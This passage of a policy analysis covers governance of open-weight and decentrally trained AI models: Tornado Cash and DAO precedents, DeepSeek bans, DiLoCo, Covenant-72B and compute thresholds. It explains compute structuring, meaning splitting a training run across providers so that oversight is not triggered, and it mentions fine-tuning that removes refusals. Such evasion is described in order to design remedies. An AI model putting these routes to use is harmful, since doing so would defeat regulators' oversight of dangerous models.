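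Distillation matters for safety rules because it can move an ability from a closed model that a government supervises into an open one that nobody can withdraw. The closed model's safeguards don't automatically transfer with the ability. Distillation also weakens compute thresholds, since the compute used to train the American model doesn't seem to count toward the Chinese developer's total.

### Four points of comparison with Tornado Cash

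Tornado Cash, the crypto tool whose core program nobody can change or switch off, is the nearest precedent in crypto for a published model.

| | Tornado Cash | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Three developers | Usually a company that plans more models |
| Host | A website and GitHub | Hugging Face, ModelScope and others |
| Copy | One set of pools that everybody shares | Many separate files |
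| User | Needs some ether and a small fee | Needs chips, or a company that rents them |

A model's publisher is usually easier to pressure. Alibaba has customers and property to lose in Europe, where its cloud business has data centres. DeepSeek, which claimed not to operate in Italy, has less to lose there. A publisher with no revenue in a market loses no money by being excluded from it, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no assets there. These penalties matter more as publishers start charging large customers.

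The American court ruling that Tornado Cash's pools were nobody's property would help a model publisher less than it helped Tornado Cash, because the publisher owns a business and issues licences. The Dutch court blamed a developer partly because he had designed something he couldn't control. That reasoning is more threatening to publishers, but no court is known to have applied it to model weights.

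The comparison with crypto mixing pools is weakest for downloaded copies of a model. Sanctions made the pools less useful by driving away honest users, but a downloaded model works equally well if everyone else deletes theirs. However, a two-year-old copy is weak by current standards, whereas a pool does not get worse with age if its cryptography holds.

Users of large models depend on hardware that somebody has to own, which gives governments a control point that the pools lacked, though a fairly weak one. Ethereum users only needed a few of the companies that assemble blocks to accept their transactions. Similarly, a model user needs only one willing cloud firm, or none if they have $400,000 to buy the hardware themselves.

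### Hosts, cloud firms and payment companies

Hugging Face, an American company, hosts open-weight models much as GitHub hosted Tornado Cash's code, and it can take down a page within minutes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is the person who uploads it, not the host, so the host has no duty to assess the model before hosting it.

Hosts have removed models, but usually too late to stop them from spreading. Meta first released Llama in February 2023 to approved researchers only. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on a message board, and Meta's takedown requests to websites didn't stop the weights from circulating. In June 2022, Hugging Face cut off downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an offensive forum, after more than 1,000 downloads.

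Payment companies can pressure a model host, as banks pressured crypto exchanges. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after its card processor objected. That July, 404 Media reported that users had re-posted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Some of the sharing had moved to another host, much as North Korea's hackers returned to Tornado Cash when police closed other mixers.

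A wider removal order would also be hard to define. A host can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but even slight retraining changes the fingerprint. If a government banned Qwen, Hugging Face would have to decide what to do with more than 100,000 modified versions, some with misleading names. The government would also have no power over ModelScope, the Chinese equivalent run by Alibaba, or over people sharing files directly with each other.

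Removing a model still has some value because it makes the model harder for people with little skill or patience to find and stops reputable companies from adopting it. Removal would reduce casual misuse much more than misuse by a state or a criminal group.

### National blocks on DeepSeek

Several governments acted against DeepSeek within weeks of its sudden success in January 2025.

| Place | Measure |
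|---|---|
| Italy | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data; the app left Italian stores |
| South Korea | Suspended new downloads of the app from February to April 2025 |
| Taiwan and Australia | Banned it from government use |
| Germany | Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google in June 2025 to consider removing the app |

The clearest change in behaviour came in South Korea, where the privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the suspended app returned after about ten weeks. Like OpenAI in Italy, the company made manageable changes to regain a market. There is little evidence on how much the suspension reduced use, because people who already had the app could keep it and the website stayed open.

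All these measures applied to DeepSeek's own service and did not restrict its model weights. At the end of January 2025, while Italy was blocking the app, Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 from their own data centres. This was a reasonable result for privacy, since their customers' questions did not go to China. But the measures would not have helped a government worried about what the model can do, because the same abilities were available from an American company or as a free download.

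### Openness and irreversible release

The events of June 2026 are good evidence for openness. A hospital or bank that relied on Fable lost it because of an order from a government in which it had no say, while one that ran an open model on its own servers was unaffected. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce also points to nearly 200 American start-ups that asked the US government not to cut them off from Chinese open models. The ministry has an interest in repeating this, but start-ups do have reason to want a cheap alternative to a few large suppliers.

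Researchers also benefit from open models because they can examine the internal workings, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version, and test safeguards in ways that a company might not allow through its own service. Lermen's experiment on Llama 2 was possible because Meta had published the weights. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring instead. It based this conclusion on marginal risk, meaning the harm that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks.

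Opponents of open release can accept all these benefits and still argue that the marginal risk has grown. Zhipu's model gave everyone abilities that Anthropic had restricted to selected users. South Korea may have seen early consequences when attackers broke into several of its largest banks in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attackers used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could have closed their account if they used its online service, but nobody could have shut off the model if they ran their own copy.

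Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A government that restricts a harmless model can lift the restriction a year later, having lost a year of benefits. If it permits a dangerous one, it can't reverse the decision. This is a reason for caution with the few models at the frontier of dangerous abilities, but not for restricting the thousands of weaker ones that bring most of the benefits to research and small businesses.

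Even a temporary delay can be useful. Anthropic's staged release of Mythos gave defenders about five months to find and repair software flaws before a comparable open model appeared. That time can help against cyberattacks because a repaired flaw stays repaired. It would help less against biological weapons, where there may be no quick repair.

Publishers can also keep some knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute trained small models on data from which they had removed material about biological threats. The models resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than it usually takes to remove refusals. But a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt, and filtering may work less well for cyberattacks, which draw on the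 same skills as ordinary programming.

A country that restricted only its own publishers would gain little while others kept releasing similar models. A US ban on open weights in 2025 would have affected Meta but not Zhipu. China's draft export controls could therefore do more to slow the spread of dangerous open models than any safety law now in force, but they would also leave foreign companies dependent on services that Beijing can switch off.

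## Decentralised training and who can be held responsible

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta trained their open-weight models on chips they owned or rented, so a government that objects to one of those models knows which company made it. In decentralised training, many independent parties contribute computers over the internet, so there may be no single company that made the model. Models trained this way are still far weaker than the best ones, but their training has already passed one of the EU's legal thresholds.

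### Distributed and decentralised training

Policy writing often uses "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue for keeping the terms separate because only a distributed run has a single organisation in charge. GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were distributed runs. OpenAI and Google each used several data centres, largely because it is hard to get enough electricity for the biggest runs in one place.

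Confusing distributed training by large companies with training by strangers can make decentralised training look either more or less worrying than it is. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who think fears about tracking such runs are overstated because only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model. That is a good argument about distributed training by large companies, which is mostly what the article describes, but it has little bearing on a weaker model trained by strangers.

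No project had become fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote. Projects usually kept a control point, either a central server that combined everyone's work or an organisation that assigned tasks and monitored the machines.

### Why training needs fast links

Training processes data in batches, adjusting the model's parameters after each batch to reduce its errors. When many chips share the work, each processes part of the batch and calculates its own adjustments. The chips then average these adjustments before starting the next batch, so that their copies of the model stay identical. Inside a data centre, the adjustments travel over cables that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, thousands of times less.

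Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek's V3 over home internet connections if the machines exchanged data after every round of adjustment. V3 has 671 billion parameters and needed about 235,000 rounds. Each exchange would take about eight days, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

Low-communication methods make the exchanges rarer. The best known is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023:

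1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own data, for many steps.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start.
4. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared model, and begin again.

Suppose two sites start with the same parameter at 10. After they train separately, it is 9.0 at one site and 9.4 at the other. The changes, −1.0 and −0.6, average −0.8, so in the simplest version of the method both sites restart from 9.2.

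DiLoCo lets sites work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which would cut the 5,000 years to ten. Sites can cut the time further by rounding the numbers they send and by sending only the largest changes, adding the rest to a later message.

Decentralised training is less efficient because sites that work alone update the model in different directions. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one site to eight wasted about a third of the computation. If the same trend continued to 10,000 sites, a project would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to get an equally good model.

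Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, suits slow connections better because most of the machines only have to generate attempts at an answer. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributed machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, but Kryś and colleagues cite a comparison in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from.

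### Covenant-72B

The largest published run of this kind trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). The company Covenant AI organised the run on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in a token called TAO for supplying computing power and other services to AI projects.

Anybody could join the run without permission, but contributors were expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A server like that costs several hundred thousand dollars and draws as much power as about ten American homes, which suggests that most of the machines were in data centres, probably rented. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, instead describes the contributors as anonymous miners on home internet connections. The run did work at connection speeds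 that good home broadband can reach.

In each round, contributors trained alone for 20 minutes and then uploaded their changes to storage accounts with Cloudflare, an American internet company. Exchanging the changes took about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing nearly 95 per cent of the time. The project exchanged changes only every 30 steps and compressed each message to about 1/146 of its size, so it sent roughly 1/4,400 as much data as ordinary training would have.

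A project that pays strangers for contributions also has to detect worthless ones. A program called a validator tested a sample of the submissions by measuring the model's errors on a little data before and after applying each one. Each contributor was assigned data to use. If a submission helped more with random data than with the assigned data, the contributor had probably copied someone else's work and got a negative score. Contributors with good scores earned tokens. The validator kept a running ranking, chose up to 20 submissions a round, and scaled down unusually large ones so that nobody could dominate the average.

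On average, about 24 contributors were active at a time, and the validator accepted work from 17 of them. At least 70 took part over the whole run. The checks measured whether a contribution improved the model. They didn't identify contributors and weren't meant to detect whether the model was becoming dangerous, so they can't replace customer identification or a safety test.

| Test (per cent correct) | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B (Meta) | K2 65B (LLM360) | INTELLECT-1 10B (earlier internet run) |
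|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande, what a pronoun refers to | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2, which Meta had trained in the normal way on nearly twice as much text. This is a real achievement for the method, but the comparison somewhat overstates it, because Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and Covenant AI could use better training data than Meta had then. The model is weak by 2026 standards. Its chat version also scored 64 per cent on a test of school maths problems, against 79 per cent for K2's.

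### Who would be the legal provider?

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). That is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a two-hundredth of California's threshold. But it is above 10^23, the level the European Commission uses as a sign that a text-generating model is general-purpose. So the model probably falls under the AI Act, with only the lighter duties for open models.

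The act puts these duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Covenant AI is fairly easy to identify as the provider here, because it designed the run and its *Covenant-72B* page on Hugging Face offers the model under an open licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium that develops a model is also usually the provider. A contributor who supplied a server for a month developed a small part of the model but didn't place it on the market.

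California's SB 53 would probably apply to the same party on a different basis if such a run ever crossed its compute threshold, because it covers anyone who "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. But few of these projects are likely to have enough revenue to face its heaviest duties.

It is harder to hold anyone responsible for a model when the people behind it are anonymous. If an anonymous account proposes a training run, strangers train the model, and another anonymous account uploads it, the law would still treat someone as the provider, but the Commission would not know whom to contact. The Commission could still act against companies that build the model into their products.

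### How fast the runs are growing

Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralised projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the computation used for frontier models had grown about fivefold a year. The largest decentralised runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than a frontier run such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, after the end of the decade.

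Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible. Ege Erdil, one of its researchers, was less confident earlier, telling Transformer that it was almost impossible on a network of ordinary computers. The case for feasibility depends on combining several methods of saving bandwidth, many of which nobody has tested together or at scale.

The harder problem is getting enough chips. The world has the equivalent of about 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, and the largest single data centre has less than 2 per cent of that total. But a project can use only the chips that owners will lend or rent to it, so Epoch AI looked at how much computing power earlier networks had gathered. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's miners have about $30 billion of equipment,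 and the same money spent on AI would buy a site able to train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. From these examples, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but thinks they are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade.

The Bitcoin comparison seems too generous. Mining machines can only mine, but the owner of an AI chip can rent it to an ordinary customer, so a project has to pay at least the market rent. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, 10^26 operations cost about $180 million, before counting the efficiency lost by training over the internet. Bittensor issues about 3,600 TAO a day, worth around $1 million at the April 2026 price, and divides it among more than 100 projects. One run of that size would take nearly half of the network's annual payout.

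Growth also seems to have slowed. The figures in Lidin and colleagues imply that Consilience, a decentralised run from 2025, used about 2.9 × 10^23 operations, so Covenant-72B raised the record by less than a factor of two. If growth had continued at 20 times a year, somebody should have published a run about nine times larger than Covenant-72B by December 2026, but apparently nobody has. BlockEden.xyz reported that Bittensor users planned to train a trillion-parameter model in May, but they don't seem to have finished one.

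The legal thresholds are fixed, so as decentralised projects grow, their training runs can cross them without catching up with the frontier. If training compute grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, a decentralised run would pass the EU's threshold around March 2027 and California's by the end of that year. With fivefold annual growth, it would pass them in early 2028 and mid-2029. Even Folding@home's peak computing power, the lower of Epoch AI's two examples, would be enough to pass the EU's threshold.

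A project also doesn't need the most computation to produce a capable model, since Anthropic trained some of its 2026 frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations. But the decentralised projects don't have Anthropic's methods, and Kryś and colleagues point out that large companies can quickly copy any improvement the small projects make.

### Compute structuring

American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000. A customer who splits $30,000 into four deposits of $7,500 to avoid the report commits a crime called structuring, even if the money was legally earned. Compute structuring applies the same idea to AI. A developer divides one training run among several compute providers so that none of them sees enough to report. Low-communication training methods make this easier because the parts of the run no longer need to be in the same building.

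Splitting a training run doesn't change the developer's obligations. The EU counts all the computation that went into a model, wherever it took place, so a developer that divides 2 × 10^25 operations among four providers still has a model above the threshold. Splitting only makes the run harder to notice, which lowers p in the comply-leave-evade model. This is evasion in Wu's sense, not regulatory arbitrage. Rahman's modelling suggests that a determined developer could avoid rules that rely only on thresholds, at considerable extra cost.

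Banks have dealt with structuring for decades, and two parts of their system have no equivalent for computing. Every American bank reports to one office, FinCEN, which can add up deposits made at different banks, and banks must also report suspicious patterns below the limit. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for compute providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. This would catch a customer who splits a run over time at one provider. Catching one who splits it across four providers would require somebody to see all four sets of records, which competitors have good commercial reasons not to share. A government office could collect the records, but no country has set one up for this purpose.

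Nobody has documented a case of compute structuring. It would currently make little sense for a developer in the EU or California, because the duties it would avoid are less of a burden than the inefficiency it would introduce. The incentive would change if a government banned large training runs or required a licence for them.

### Registries, rewards and inspections

Rahman recommends several remedies that don't depend on detecting a single large cluster. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international agreement to halt the largest training runs, so he designed the remedies for a much stricter system than any law now in force.

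A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and when it changes hands or goes out of use. It suits this problem because spreading out a training run wastes computation, so the developer has to get more chips. But a registry that covers only new chips would miss those already sold. If the world's stock doubles every year, the registry will cover seven-eighths of it after three years. The unregistered eighth would be today's stock of 15.7 million H100-equivalents, about 50 times the largest data centre, minus any no longer working. Governments would have to register existing chips too, or wait for them to wear out. Location checks on new chips have the same gap.

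Rewards for whistleblowers would work with the chips that exist now. In larger cases, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in 2026, would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. Rahman argues that rewards are especially useful against decentralised training because running many sites takes more people than running one. If each person who knows about a secret run has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of a report is about 10 per cent with ten people and 63 per cent with 100.

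However, the reward has to come out of a penalty. A share of California's maximum fine would be at most $300,000, which may not persuade an engineer who expects reporting to end their career, and an anonymous project might never pay a fine. SB 53's protection for employees also would not cover a stranger whom the project pays in tokens.

Short-notice inspections have a precedent in arms control. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 a year at the other's nuclear sites. Inspecting one site of a hidden training run could produce evidence about the others. But inspectors need legal access, and some sites might be in countries that refuse it. Even an established inspection system also lasts only while both governments want it. The New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

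These remedies are aimed at a company that hides a training run. Covenant AI did not hide its run. It published progress reports, including *Checkpoint-One*, and the blockchain recorded the contributors' identifiers. A regulator could have found the run easily but would have had trouble deciding whom to hold responsible, which crypto regulators have had to do in court.

### Ooki DAO

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose token holders vote on how to manage a shared program. The company bZeroX ran a program on Ethereum that let people bet on token prices with borrowed money. The company hadn't registered with the CFTC and didn't identify its customers. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control of the program to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO. They told the DAO's members that the change would protect the project from regulators because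 nobody would be left who could comply.

In September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its two founders, Bean and Kistner, for $250,000 and sued the DAO on the same day. It delivered the court papers to the DAO through a help chat box on its website and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick later had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner as well, because they still held tokens. He ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association, like a club without a charter, and that the CFTC could sue it. Nobody defended it in court. In June 2023 Orrick ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and close its website, and banned it from trading.

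So giving control to a crowd didn't protect the project from a lawsuit. But because the DAO lost by default, the court never heard a full defence, and the case is better evidence that a government can sue such a group than that it can collect money from one.

The CFTC treated everyone who had voted with their tokens as a member of the association. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, arguing that the law gave no basis for this and that it would discourage people from taking part in governance. Her objection matters for AI because, if voting makes a token holder liable, someone who votes to add a safety test takes on more legal risk than someone who collects the profits without voting.

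Private lawsuits have gone further. In 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let victims of a $55 million theft from the same project argue that its token holders were in a general partnership, where each partner can be liable for all of the group's debts. In November 2024 a judge in San Francisco allowed a similar claim against Lido DAO, an Ethereum service, and three investment firms that allegedly helped run it, including Andreessen Horowitz. He dismissed the claim against a fourth investor, whose role seemed smaller. Both rulings only allowed the claims to proceed, but they give wealthy investors a reason to check what a DAO is doing.

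### Who is reachable in a training project

| Party | Example in crypto | Counterpart on Bittensor | If they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Bean and Kistner | Covenant AI | Others can restart from public code |
| Token holders with influence | Lido's investors | Large TAO holders and the people with upgrade keys | The network may stall or split |
| Code maintainers | Tornado Cash's developers | The training software's programmers | The current version still runs |
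| Large contributors | Ethereum's block builders | Owners of B200 servers | Training slows until others join |

In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor in a dispute over who controlled the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that three people hold the keys needed to upgrade it. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused one of Bittensor's founders, Jacob Steeves, of controlling all three people and of cutting off token payments to Covenant AI's projects. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves said he had no power to suspend payments and no more privileges than any other TAO holder. He said he had only sold some of his own tokens, which changes payments the same way anyone's trades do. He didn't respond to the claim about the keys.

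If Dare is right, a regulator could treat Steeves much as FinCEN treated Zhao, whose control linked Binance's companies. Even if Steeves is right, three people can change the network's software, whereas no one could change Tornado Cash's pools. But being able to upgrade a network doesn't make someone the developer of every model trained on it, just as Ethereum's programmers didn't run Tornado Cash.

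After Covenant AI left, users restarted its three projects from the public code, according to BlockEden.xyz. A government that had prosecuted the company would have had someone to hold responsible for Covenant-72B, but it might not have prevented another training run.

Large contributors are a better control point in decentralised training than in crypto. Tornado Cash needed only a few willing block builders because each transaction is tiny. A training run needs many expensive machines for weeks or months, and it slows down when machines are withdrawn. If half of Covenant-72B's contributors had stopped and nobody had replaced them, the rest of the run would have taken about twice as long. Compute providers could also have cut off the contributors who rented servers.

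Governments could also intervene through the way contributors are paid. Contributors have to sell their tokens to cover rent and electricity, and most would use an exchange that a government can order to delist TAO. Bittensor's investors want regulated markets too. Grayscale, an American asset manager, applied in 2026 to list a fund holding TAO on a New York exchange. But delisting the token would also harm more than 100 other projects, most of which have nothing to do with training large models.

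Making every contributor liable would be worse still. Kryś and colleagues list benefits of decentralised training, such as letting data owners help train a model without handing over their data, and giving people an alternative to a few powerful companies. Hospitals and the sort of volunteers who ran Folding@home won't join a project if they could owe all of its debts. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021, which protects members and gives courts a named organisation to deal with. An AI law could similarly protect contributors to projects that name a coordinator who accepts the provider's duties. Projects that wanted to avoid those duties would not register, so the government would still need some way to hold their largest contributors responsible.
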